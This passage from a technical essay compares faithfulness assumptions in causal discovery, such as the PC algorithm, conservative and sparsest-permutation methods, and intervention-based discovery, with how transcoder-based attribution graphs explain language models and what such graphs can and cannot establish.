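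The shape of the graph matters a great deal. Uhler and colleagues proved lower bounds for three shapes, each of the form 1 − (1 − λ)ᵐ. For p variables, m is p − 1 in a tree, where exactly one path connects any two variables. It is p + (p − 1)(p − 2)/2 in a ring, where there are two paths. In the third shape, one variable influences another through p − 2 parallel two-step routes, and m is (p − 2)(2ᵖ⁻³ + 1). For ten variables, the formulas give these minimum shares of systems that violate strong faithfulness:

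| Graph | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 61% | 9% | 0.9% |
| Ring | 99% | 37% | 4.5% |
| Eight parallel routes | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 64% |

They also simulated 10,000 random graphs for each setting, drawing every coefficient uniformly between −1 and 1. The next table shows their results for ten variables with an average of two connections each, alongside the number of observations needed to detect a correlation of size λ, according to the earlier formula.

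| λ | Observations for 80% power | Systems that violate λ-strong faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 780 | nearly all |
| 0.01 | about 78,000 | about 90% |
| 0.001 | about 7.8 million | about 70% |

A system counts as a violation if even one of its many correlations is too small, so a share of 90% does not mean that PC would get 90% of the arrows wrong. PC also does not test every correlation. When Uhler and colleagues repeated the simulation with only the correlations between directly connected variables, and only the smaller conditioning sets, the shares fell slightly. The shares also depend on the coefficients being drawn uniformly. All the surfaces pass through the point where every coefficient is zero, so the shares would be higher if most real effects were weak and lower if most were strong.

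Stronger effects only partly solve the problem. In another simulation, every coefficient was at least 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 in absolute value. This helped a lot in trees, where a correlation can only be small if some arrow along the path is weak. It made hardly any difference in graphs with many parallel routes, because strong effects along different routes can still cancel. More data also helps only slowly. For strong faithfulness to become likely at the λ that PC needs, the number of variables in a tree must grow more slowly than the square root of the sample size, even if each variable has few connections, and in a graph with parallel routes it must grow more slowly than the logarithm of the sample size.

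### Leaving doubtful cases undecided

If strong faithfulness is rarely true, an algorithm could make weaker assumptions and draw conclusions less often. *Adjacency-Faithfulness and Conservative Causal Inference* (Ramsey, Spirtes and Zhang, 2012, originally from 2006) separates the two parts of causal faithfulness that PC uses. Adjacency-faithfulness requires directly connected variables to be dependent given any set of the others, which justifies deleting lines. Orientation-faithfulness concerns triples in which X and Z both connect to Y but not to each other. If Y is a collider, X and Z must be dependent given any set that contains Y. Otherwise, they must be dependent given any set that excludes Y.

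An analyst who assumes adjacency-faithfulness can test orientation-faithfulness, as the conservative PC algorithm does. It looks for every set of variables connected to X, or connected to Z, that makes X and Z independent, whereas PC relies on the one set it recorded. If none of these sets contains Y, the algorithm draws a collider at Y, and if all of them do, it rules one out. If only some do, it marks the triple as ambiguous. Ramsey and colleagues proved that its conclusions are correct whenever adjacency-faithfulness holds and the independence tests are perfect.

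They then compared the two algorithms on random linear systems of 5 to 100 variables, with 1,000 observations each and about 5% of the arrows extremely weak. Conservative PC drew far fewer false arrowheads, missed about as many true ones, and took only slightly longer. Exact violations have probability zero in such systems, so conservative PC's advantage came from handling near-violations and sampling errors better. But it marked about 30% of the triples as ambiguous in the sparser graphs and 40% in the denser ones.

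Conservative PC's extra caution does not help in the room example. Once a test has missed the correlation of 0.07 and the line between the window and the temperature has been removed, the algorithm checks whether the two are also independent given the heating. They are clearly dependent, so the only separating set is the empty one, and the algorithm draws the wrong collider without marking it as ambiguous. Even when conservative PC marks nothing as ambiguous, causal faithfulness may not hold. *Foundations of Causal Discovery on Groups of Variables* (2023) points out that some distributions satisfy both parts of the assumption and still violate the full assumption. These violations do not mislead PC about the graph, but conservative PC will not detect them.

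Spirtes and Zhang (2014), in *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption*, also weaken adjacency-faithfulness. Triangle-faithfulness applies only to three variables, X, Y and Z, that all connect directly to one another. If Y is not a collider between X and Z, they must be dependent given any set without Y, and if Y is a collider, they must be dependent given any set with Y. The "very conservative" algorithm treats each deleted line as only apparently absent. It confirms the absence if the triple is ambiguous, since a real triangle could not produce that ambiguity under the assumption. It also confirms all absences if every way of resolving the ambiguous triples gives a graph that satisfies the Markov condition. The number of graphs to check can double with each ambiguous triple, and the algorithm sometimes fails to confirm real absences.

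But the room's causal graph is a triangle, so exact cancellation in it violates the assumption. The graph with the wrong collider satisfies the Markov condition and nothing is ambiguous, so the algorithm marks the window's arrow as definitely absent.

To address near-cancellation, Spirtes and Zhang propose k-triangle-faithfulness, which applies the idea of the k-constraint only to triangles. They prove that this is enough for uniform consistency in linear systems with normal noise. *Nonlinearity, Feedback and Uniform Consistency in Causal Structural Learning* (2023) notes that fewer arrows can be directed under the weaker assumption. Spirtes and Zhang say it is unclear whether their weaker assumptions are much more likely to hold, or whether the modified algorithms are much more accurate in practice.

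### Choosing the graph with the fewest arrows

Another response is to compare whole graphs instead of deleting lines one at a time. Raskutti and Uhler's sparsest-permutation algorithm considers every order of the variables. For each order, it draws an arrow from an earlier variable to a later one if the two are dependent given all the other variables before the later one. It then chooses the order that needs the fewest arrows. This preference for graphs with fewer arrows is also known as frugality.

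With perfect tests, the sparsest-permutation algorithm succeeds exactly when the true graph has fewer arrows than any graph that satisfies the Markov condition but implies different independences. Raskutti and Uhler proved that this condition is strictly weaker than adjacency- and orientation-faithfulness together. One of their examples has the arrows 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 and 1 → 4, with a cancellation that makes variables 1 and 2 independent given variable 4. An algorithm that deletes a line whenever it finds an independence loses the arrow from 1 to 2. But any graph that omits this arrow and still satisfies the Markov condition must add at least two that the true graph lacks, so the sparsest-permutation algorithm finds the right answer.

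In the room under exact cancellation, however, the method chooses the wrong collider, which has one arrow fewer than the true graph. With the −0.9 coefficient, every ordering of the variables needs three arrows, and an analyst with enough data would correctly conclude that all three variables are connected. With 200 observations, the test misses the small correlation more than 80% of the time, and the method then chooses the two-arrow graph again. Raskutti and Uhler therefore need a version of their assumption with a threshold λ to prove uniform consistency. This version is weaker than strong faithfulness but still excludes this kind of case.

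The sparsest-permutation algorithm can also do worse than competing algorithms when a test wrongly finds dependence. In the chain 1 → 2 → 3 → 4, suppose a test wrongly finds that variables 1 and 4 are dependent given 2 and 3. An algorithm that searches for any separating set can still delete the line between 1 and 4, because they are independent given 3 alone, but the sparsest-permutation algorithm adds a false arrow.

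In simulations with up to eight variables, it recovered the correct connections more often than PC and three other methods. But ten variables have more than 3.6 million possible orders. *Relaxed Sparsest-Permutation Formulation for Causal Discovery at Scale* (2026) describes later versions that search by making small changes to an order instead of trying them all. These versions still need many independence tests or repeated model fits for each candidate.

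### Nonlinear systems and neural networks

Most of these results concern linear systems. Olko, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Since Faithfulness Fails*, studied nonlinear systems in which each variable is the output of a small random neural network applied to its causes, plus noise. They measured dependence with rank correlations. For each dataset, they estimated the threshold λ that best separates the pairs that should be dependent from those that should not. Strong faithfulness again became rarer as graphs grew larger and denser. With six variables and an average of one connection each, about half of the systems satisfied it at λ = 0.03, and about 20% at λ = 0.1.

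To find out how much this matters, they built a discovery method for five variables that deliberately uses a lot of computation. It trains separate networks for every variable and every possible set of causes, then scores every possible graph. This removes two common sources of error: an incomplete search and networks that cannot represent the true relationships. Of 90 datasets, the method identified the right family of graphs for 26 with 250 observations, 34 with 2,500 and 35 with 8,000. Datasets it solved with only 20 observations had an estimated λ of around 0.2, while those it solved only with 8,000 were all below 0.05.

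Olko and colleagues also tested four published neural methods on 90 systems of ten variables, with 8,000 observations each. The methods made more errors on systems with a lower estimated λ (rank correlation −0.46). They conclude that faithfulness is a critical bottleneck and that the field needs a different approach. The five-variable experiment is good evidence that weak dependences limit discovery from finite data, but the correlation of −0.46 is harder to interpret. Denser graphs tend to have a lower λ, and they also contain more arrows to get wrong. The estimates of λ use rank correlations, which can miss a strong relationship that rises and then falls, so a low estimate does not always mean that the dependence is weak. One of the four methods stopped improving after 250 observations and another after about 800, even though more data makes weaker dependences detectable, so some of the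 errors probably come from the methods themselves.

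## How an attribution graph is built and what it asserts

In causal discovery, analysts infer arrows from correlations because they cannot see the mechanisms that produced the data. Researchers can inspect every weight in a language model, so they can calculate the arrows of an attribution graph. The difficulty is deciding what the arrows should connect. Since individual neurons are hard to interpret, researchers use transcoder features as nodes and calculate how these affect one another.

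### From neurons to transcoder features

The core of the method that Ameisen and colleagues published in March 2025 comes from *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024). At the time, researchers mostly found features with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few dictionary entries. To see how a feature before an MLP affects one after it, they had to trace the effect through very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and the effect changed with the input. An experiment on one prompt might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature, but not whether English surnames would activate it too.

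A transcoder takes the MLP's place. For an MLP input x, it computes

z = ReLU(Ex + b)
output = Dz + b′

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and z is the vector of feature activations. Each feature has an encoder vector (a row of the matrix E), which determines what it responds to, and a decoder vector (a column of D), which it adds to the output, scaled by its activation. Training minimises the squared difference between the transcoder's output and the MLP's, plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the activations. The penalty keeps most features at zero on any input.

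Since the output is a plain sum of decoder vectors, the direct contribution of one feature to a later one at the same token is easy to calculate:

(activation of the earlier feature) × (its decoder vector · the later feature's encoder vector)

Only the activation depends on the prompt. The inner product of the two vectors is fixed once training ends, so it describes the connection for all inputs. Dunefsky and colleagues also worked out the contribution that passes through an attention head. To trace a circuit, they started from one feature, kept its largest inputs, and did the same for each of those. In a blind comparison on a model with 410 million parameters, they found an interpretable pattern in 41 of 50 random transcoder features and 38 of 50 sparse-autoencoder features.

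### Features that write to several layers

These are per-layer transcoders (PLTs), whose features write only to the output of their own layer. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) instead. Its features read the residual stream at one layer, and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x(ℓ) is the stream at layer ℓ and y(ℓ) the output of the original MLP there, then the feature activations a(ℓ) and the reconstruction ŷ(ℓ) are

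a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))
ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

JumpReLU outputs zero below a threshold and leaves larger numbers unchanged. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

reconstruction loss = Σ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖², summed over layers
sparsity loss = μ Σ tanh(c × ‖D(i)‖ × a(i)), summed over features

Here D(i) concatenates all the decoder vectors of feature i, and the researchers choose the constants μ and c. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so increasing the activation of an already strongly active feature adds little to the loss. The loss mainly depends on how many features are active.

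Cross-layer features shorten the paths in a graph. Language models often amplify the same information layer after layer, and a PLT uses a new feature for each repetition. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the PLT graph has a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, where the CLT graph uses only features in layer 1. The average path from the prompt's tokens to the output is 3.7 steps long in the PLT graph and 2.3 in the CLT graph. However, a CLT is much larger, with roughly L/2 times as many decoder parameters as a PLT for a model with L layers.

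Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs for their 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, of which 88 are active per token on average. The largest for Haiku has 30 million, of which 235 are active. The normalised reconstruction error, averaged over layers, is about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku.

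### The replacement model

Accurate reconstruction is harder in the replacement model, where every MLP is swapped for its reconstruction, than it was in the transcoder's training. Every feature read the original model's activations during training, but in the replacement model, features in later layers read a residual stream that already contains errors from earlier layers, so errors can build up.

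The 50% next-token agreement for the 18-layer model's largest CLT was measured only on tokens that the original model predicts correctly with less than 80% confidence. Agreement is probably higher on ordinary text, which also includes easier tokens. But a replacement model that chooses a different token half the time on the harder ones is a weak basis for explaining any particular answer, so the researchers correct it for each prompt they study.

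### Fixing the model to one prompt

To build the local replacement model, researchers run the original model on the prompt, record its activations and make three changes to the replacement model.

1. They freeze the attention weights, also called attention patterns. Attention still moves information between positions, but in fixed proportions.
2. They freeze the normalisation denominators. Before a component reads the stream, the model divides it by a measure of its overall size, and this divisor becomes a constant.
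3. At each layer and position, they add an error term, equal to the original MLP's output minus the transcoder's reconstruction.

The only remaining nonlinearity is the threshold in each feature. The local replacement model now matches every activation and output of the original on this prompt, but this follows from the arithmetic alone and is not evidence for the features. Suppose an MLP's output is the single number 5. A good transcoder might produce 4.8, which makes the error term 0.2. A useless transcoder whose features never activate produces 0, which makes the error term 5. The transcoder's output plus the error term is 5 in both cases, so the next layer receives exactly what it would have received in the original model. The same is true of every later layer.

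The match is therefore no evidence about mechanism, since a transcoder with random weights would achieve it too. It also holds only for this prompt, because the error terms are specific to the input. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026), which applies the method to the Qwen-3 family of open models, notes this limitation of the error terms. On a prompt where the MLP's output is 1, the useless transcoder with its old error term would still give 5. The size of the error terms is more informative than the match, because it measures how much of the computation the features failed to reproduce.

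### Calculating the edges

An attribution graph has four types of node. Token nodes hold the embeddings of the prompt's tokens. Each feature node represents a feature active at a particular position. Error nodes hold the error terms, and they have outgoing edges but no incoming ones because nothing in the graph explains where those terms come from. Output nodes hold the model's scores, or logits, for the most likely next tokens.

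The edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the source's activation. The factor w(s→t) is the change in the target's input for each unit of the source's activation, with all other features held fixed. Tokens and errors have no activation, so their whole vector takes the place of the decoder vector.

To find w, the researchers take each vector the source writes before the target's layer, follow it through the frozen model, and compute its inner product with the target's encoder vector. Following the vector through the model means multiplying it by a Jacobian, which is a sum over all linear routes from source to target because the nonlinear parts are frozen. At each layer, a route either stays in the residual stream, which leaves the vector unchanged, or passes through an attention head, which multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix and by the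 attention weight and may move it to another position.

One edge can combine routes whose contributions partly cancel. For example, suppose a source with activation 2 reaches a target at the same position by two routes. The route through the residual stream contributes 0.5. The other goes through an attention head with a weight of 0.25, which transforms the vector so that its inner product with the encoder is −0.8. This route contributes 0.25 × (−0.8) = −0.2. The sum is w = 0.3, so the edge weight is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6.

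Leaving aside constant bias terms, a feature's incoming edges add up exactly to its preactivation, the value that must exceed a threshold for the feature to activate. *DifFRACT* (2026), which extends the method to image-generating diffusion models, gives two reasons for decomposing the preactivation rather than the activation: the decomposition is exact, and it is still informative when the feature is below its threshold and has zero activation.

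Calculating the edges takes little compute because a single backward pass, the procedure that computes derivatives during training, gives all the edges into one target. Hanna and Ameisen limit this to the 7,500 most influential features, and their graphs take from a few seconds to a minute or two to build for models of up to 14 billion parameters.

### Influence in a four-node graph

A full graph can have millions of edges, so the researchers need a measure of which ones matter. In a small example graph with a token T, an error node R, a feature F and an output O, T contributes 1.6 to F and R contributes 0.4, so F's preactivation is 2. This exceeds F's threshold, so its activation is also 2. If the weight w(F→O) is 1.5, the edge from F to O is 2 × 1.5 = 3. T and R also have direct edges to O of −1 and 1, so the logit is 3 − 1 + 1 = 3.

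To calculate influence, Ameisen and colleagues replace every edge weight with its absolute value and then scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. The absolute weights into O are 3, 1 and 1, which become 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Those into F become 0.8 for T and 0.2 for R. These numbers form a matrix A, with a row for each target and a column for each source. Multiplying A by itself gives the strength of all two-step paths, A³ gives that of three-step paths, and so on. The total over paths of every length is

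B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The longest path in this example has two steps, so B = A + A². The row of B for the output gives the influence of each node:

| Node | Signed edge to O | Direct influence | Influence through F | Total influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T (token) | −1 | 0.20 | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | 0.68 |
| F (feature) | 3 | 0.60 | – | 0.60 |
| R (error) | 1 | 0.20 | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 0.32 |

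If there are several output nodes, the researchers average their rows, weighted by the probability of each token.

Influence measures how much passes along the paths, not the net effect. In the signed graph, T lowers the logit by 1 directly and raises it by 1.6 × 1.5 = 2.4 through F, so its net contribution is 1.4. The influence score adds the two routes as if they had the same sign.

Pruning first ranks the nodes by these influence scores and keeps the top ones that together account for about 80% of the total influence. It then scores each remaining edge by multiplying its normalised weight by the influence of its target, and keeps the top edges that account for about 98% of the total score. An output node has no influence on itself, so its token's probability is used instead.

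In the example, the influences add up to 1.60, and T and F account for 1.28, exactly 80%. Pruning therefore removes the error node R and keeps the three edges among T, F and O. The pruned graph appears to explain the output through the token and the feature alone, although 32% of the influence on the output originates in the error node. In real graphs, pruning with these thresholds typically keeps about one in ten nodes and one in 500 edges.

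### How much the features account for

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines two scores for how much of a graph's influence bypasses the error nodes. Completeness is the share of each node's input that comes from tokens and features rather than errors, averaged over nodes and weighted by their influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of complete paths to the output that start at a token and pass only through features.

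In the four-node graph, F and O each get 80% of their input from tokens and features, so completeness is 0.80. The replacement score is 0.68, which is T's influence divided by the combined influence of T and R (1.00). It is lower than completeness because a path doesn't count if an error enters at any step. For pruned graphs, the researchers count everything they removed as error, so a graph cannot score well just because its error nodes were pruned.

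Ameisen and colleagues give both scores for their graphs of "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone":

| Replacement model | Completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| CLT, 10 million features | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| PLTs, 10 million features | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The large gap in the second column is probably due to the longer paths in PLT graphs. If 80% of the input at every step avoided error nodes, 64% of two-step paths would be free of them, but only 41% of four-step paths would be.

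*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports completeness scores of about 0.95 and replacement scores of about 0.8 for CLTs trained on two small open models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. These scores are hard to compare with those for the 18-layer model because the models and prompts differ. *Turn-Averaged SAEs* found that both scores rose with conversation length but could not yet explain why.

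A replacement model that imitates the original's output better does not necessarily give a better graph. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from five organisations that replicated the method in 2025, further trained a variant of PLTs for GPT-2 to make the replacement model's predictions match the original's. The divergence between the two models' predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. The replacement score measures how much of the influence in the local replacement model passes through features. That share could be large even if the original model computes its answer differently, so the score does not measure mechanistic faithfulness.

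### The tools since 2025

Most researchers now draw these graphs with an open-source library that Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe in *circuit-tracer*. It calculates and prunes the graph, displays it for labelling, and lets users change features to see how the output responds. It can handle models of up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion for earlier open tools for feature circuits. Users can also create graphs without writing code on the website Neuronpedia, where they had made more than 7,000 by the time of the 2025 replication, according to Lindsey and colleagues.

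Transcoders are now available for larger models. The PyPI page for *circuit-tracer* 0.5.0, released in 2026, lists a CLT for OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS and PLTs for Google's Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Training a CLT has also become easier. Draye and colleagues used their own open library to train one with about a million features for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on a single machine with eight GPUs.

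Other researchers have extended the method. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the same edge formula to a model that reads both images and text. In 2026, Neuronpedia added a tool from the OpenMOSS team that also traces how attention patterns form, a step the original graphs leave out.

### What a reader of the graph accepts

Ameisen and colleagues' main worked example is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". After pruning the graph, they grouped similar features by hand and labelled each group. The graph has three main routes, starting from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each route leads to features that promote the word's first letter in the right place, then to features for "say DAG", and then to the output.

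The calculated edges are exact for the local replacement model on this prompt. A reader who uses the graph to explain the original language model has to accept four kinds of claim about that model.

A node's presence in the graph implies that its feature matters to the output. The "Digital" nodes, for example, imply that the model would have been less likely to answer "DAG" if those features had been inactive. This is a strong claim. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) ranks such claims on a scale from a feature's presence in the activations to an explanation of the network's computation. Finding that a feature is active supports only a claim near the bottom, and claims near the top require intervening on the feature and measuring the change in behaviour.

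An edge means that one node directly changes another in a particular direction and amount. As in a causal graph, "direct" depends on which nodes the graph includes, and a PLT graph of the same prompt might put several nodes in between. Single edges are also hard to test. Ameisen and colleagues point out that when they change a feature in the original model with attention frozen, its immediate effect on the next feature is almost certain to match the graph. The same decoder vector, fixed weights and encoder vector determine both the prediction and the result.

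A chain of edges is more likely to be wrong than a single edge. The graph implies that "Digital" raises the "say D" features, that these raise "say DAG", and that the model produced its answer through this sequence. This is true only if the original MLPs respond to a change in "Digital" roughly as the transcoder features do, which the graph's construction does not ensure. Perturbation experiments are therefore mainly useful for testing what happens after the first step.

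All three claims concern a single prompt. Lindsey and colleagues compare attribution graphs to "execution traces". A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. A causal graph, by contrast, usually describes a whole population of cases.

The fourth claim is that any route the graph omits is negligible. The word "National" has almost no influence in the "DAG" graph, but the researchers suspect that it affects where the model directs its attention, which the graph cannot show because the attention patterns are frozen. A route can also be missing because it runs through an error node, depends on a feature staying inactive, or scored below the pruning threshold. Concluding from a missing edge that there is no influence is the same kind of inference the PC algorithm makes when it deletes an edge after finding no correlation.

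## Which parts of the argument apply to a network whose wiring is known

The most serious objection to comparing the two fields is that interpretability researchers already have the causal graph that causal discovery tries to infer, because a neural network's weights specify all of its arrows. Geiger and colleagues argue that researchers can measure and set every activation in a neural network exactly, so they can test claims about its structure far more strictly than claims about weather, brains or economies.

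### What a known order removes

Knowing the order of the variables removes the faithfulness problem, as Uhler and colleagues noted for their three-variable system. The analyst then needs only three of the system's six correlations: X₁ with X₂, X₁ with X₃ given X₂, and X₂ with X₃ given X₁. Each is zero exactly when one particular arrow is absent, so the other coefficients cannot make it zero by cancelling out.

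The order of computation in a language model is known. Its layers run in sequence, and attention carries information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, never the reverse. A feature in layer 9 cannot influence one in layer 4, so an attribution graph would not include that arrow. PC's reversal of the arrow from the heating to the temperature therefore has no counterpart in an attribution graph.

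Researchers who calculate edges from weights also avoid sampling error. Someone who could read the three coefficients in the thermostat example would not need 1,600 observations to find a nearly cancelled effect.

These advantages apply only to the variables that the weights connect. In the original model, those are neurons and positions in the residual stream. In the replacement model, they are features, but the weights between features belong to the replacement model. Researchers therefore know the wiring of both models but still have to infer how the two are related. Sampling error also returns here, because the features depend on the finite sample of text used to train the transcoders.

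### The inference that remains

Someone who uses an attribution graph to explain the original model reasons roughly like this:

1. The features stand for quantities that the original model computes with.
2. On a large sample of text, the transcoders' outputs closely match those of the original MLPs.
3. If the transcoders produced these outputs by different steps, the outputs would almost certainly differ somewhere in the sample.
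4. So the replacement model computes its results by the same steps as the original.
5. The edges of the attribution graph are exact for the local replacement model.
6. So the graph describes how the original model reached its answer.

Researchers can measure how closely a replacement model's outputs match the original network's, and the edges of the attribution graph are exact as a matter of arithmetic. But they have to assume that different steps would produce different outputs. This assumption plays the same role as causal faithfulness in the PC algorithm, which infers a missing arrow from an independence. Readers of an attribution graph infer a shared mechanism from matching outputs, and both inferences depend on misleading coincidences being rare.

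The measure-zero argument gives this assumption little support, because training adjusts a transcoder's parameters until the outputs match. The match is intended, like the constant number of deaths in the city that hires police to offset the effect of its better roads.

A small example shows how badly the argument can fail. Suppose part of an MLP outputs x₁, and x₁ equals another quantity, x₂, throughout the training text. A replacement that outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ matches perfectly on that text whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1. The replacements that fit form a line, and the correct one (w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0) is a single point on it, so it has measure zero among them. More varied text helps, since a single sentence in which x₁ and x₂ differ rules out every wrong choice, but researchers rarely know which sentences they need.

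### Variables without noise of their own

The known-order argument also depends on noise. Suppose the heating follows the window exactly, so that X₂ = X₁ with no ε₂. Then

X₃ = a₁₃X₁ + a₂₃X₂ + ε₃ = (a₁₃ + a₂₃)X₁ + ε₃

and the data determine only the sum of the two coefficients. Once the analyst knows X₂, nothing is left of X₁ to vary, so there is no correlation to test.

Every activation in a language model is like this heating, because the prompt determines all of them. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) explains the consequence for a chain X → Y → Z in which Y is an exact function of X. Once X is known, learning Y gives no further information about Z. Y and Z are therefore independent given X, although an arrow connects them, and PC deletes that arrow. PC also correctly finds that X and Z are independent given Y, so it leaves Z connected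 to nothing.

This violation occurs for every function that could link X to Y, whereas cancellation requires special parameter values. *Factored space models* (2024) gives an example in which X is a list of numbers, Y is their average, and Z is Y plus noise. X and Z are independent given Y, and Y and Z are independent given X. Any causal graph with both of these separations would also separate Z from X and Y jointly. But Z depends on Y, so no graph matches the independences exactly. In Zhang and Spirtes' terms, the violation is detectable, though PC does not test for it.

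Nearly exact relations cause a milder version of the problem. Let X have variance 1, let Y be X plus noise with standard deviation 0.1, and let Z be Y plus noise with standard deviation 1. The correlation between Y and Z is 0.71, but it falls to 0.10 given X, and detecting that partial correlation with 80% power takes about 790 observations. According to *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025), such relations should be expected wherever variables are almost copies, such as measurements at neighbouring points on a weather grid. The features that a per-layer transcoder uses to repeat the same information across layers are probably near-copies too.

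A method that inferred circuits from which features tend to be active together would therefore make errors whether or not it conditioned on the prompt. If it ignored the prompt, it would link features that merely respond to words that often appear together, such as "New" and "York". Conditioning on the whole prompt would make every dependence vanish. Conditioning on some upstream features would remove some of the spurious links but also some of the real dependences. Such a method can also miss connections that involve two inputs at once. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) lists XOR connections as a source of faithfulness violations, alongside cancellation and determinism. An XOR gate outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and if the inputs are fair coin flips, the output is independent of each input taken alone.

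Attribution graphs avoid these errors because researchers calculate their edges from weights. The errors can still occur earlier, when the transcoder learns its features, because training uses only the activations that the text happens to produce.

### Interventions that have no visible effect

Researchers can supply the missing variation by setting an activation and seeing what changes. But an intervention reveals a cause only if its effect is detectable, so inferring causes from interventions also requires a faithfulness condition. *Deriving Causal Order from Single-Variable Interventions* (2024) assumes that intervening on a variable produces a change above a threshold ε in every variable downstream of it. According to *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions* (2023), Tian and Pearl made a similar assumption in 2001, without the threshold. They showed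 that this assumption is enough to determine which variables are downstream of which, but not which arrows are direct.

The room violates this condition because opening the window leaves the temperature unchanged. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler, 2026) proposes a weaker condition. It requires a visible change only in variables whose sole path from the intervened variable is a single arrow. For the window, that is the heating. Every variable that influences anything has at least one such neighbour. Any second path to a direct effect must pass through another direct effect earlier in the causal order, so the earliest direct effect has no second path.

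To find the remaining arrows, the experimenter intervenes on several variables at once. In the room example, holding the heating fixed reveals the window's direct arrow. Mazaheri and colleagues prove that this works in general if the experimenter can block all indirect routes between two variables at once. If κ is the largest number of separate routes between any two variables that have no direct arrow, intervening on up to κ + 1 variables at a time is enough. The number of experiments grows with the square of the number of variables.

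Researchers can block many routes at once in a language model by holding thousands of activations fixed in a single run. This is an advantage over causal discovery in fields such as biology, where blocking many routes is rarely possible. Holding all the intermediate features fixed isolates one edge, but single edges are almost certain to match the graph anyway. To test a longer chain, researchers have to let the intermediate features respond, and then one response can offset another. If disabling a feature leaves the output unchanged, the feature may have no influence, or something else may have compensated.

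Interventions on networks can also mislead by producing effects that don't reflect how the network normally works. In causal discovery, an intervention on a variable changes only what lies downstream of it, so a visible effect is good evidence of a causal path. Interpretability researchers often intervene on a direction, which is a weighted combination of many neurons that they choose themselves. Changing it can put the network into a state that no prompt would produce.

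### How many explanations fit one network

The theory of causal abstraction defines what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. Researchers pair each variable of the algorithm with some part of the network's activations, intervene on both, and check whether the outputs agree. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026) gives an example from addition. A language model adds 27 and 64, and since 7 + 4 is more than 9, the algorithm carries a one. The researchers also run the model on 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry. In the first run, they then replace the activations thought to represent the carry with the corresponding activations from the second. If they have found the right activations, the answer changes from 91 to 81. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps that give the predicted answer.

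Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether tests like this single out one explanation. The network they trained to compute XOR had two hidden layers of three neurons each, which made it small enough to check every possibility. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates. When they started from two candidate algorithms instead, they found 159 ways to map them onto the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

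As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-based search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-based one. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation.

These counts probably exaggerate the problem for language models. Two circuits that differ by a single connection count as two explanations, and apart from added noise, XOR has only four inputs on which explanations could differ. Méloux and colleagues also found that the number fell significantly, though not to one, when they trained a network on up to four logic gates at once, so richer tasks leave fewer explanations. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that fit perfectly. Choosing the sparsest explanation did not single one out in their experiments either.

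Causal discovery has a similar problem, since chains and forks imply the same independences. But statisticians can describe all the graphs that fit, and they know which arrows those graphs share. Nobody has a comparable description of all the replacement models that match a given language model.

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that lets them do so. This is reasonable for many purposes, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to know whether the model actually used "say D" as an intermediate step in producing "DAG".

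### Can every network be matched to every algorithm?

The results of these tests depend heavily on which pairings of variables with activations researchers allow. Usually they allow only linear ones, such as rotating the space of activations and reading off one coordinate. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without this restriction, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it. The proof makes four other assumptions: the possible inputs can be listed, every layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart, each layer has some state that produces any given output, and the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order. A sufficiently complicated pairing can then work like a lookup table. It can identify the input from the activations, compute the algorithm's output after the swap, and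 set the activations to values that produce that output.

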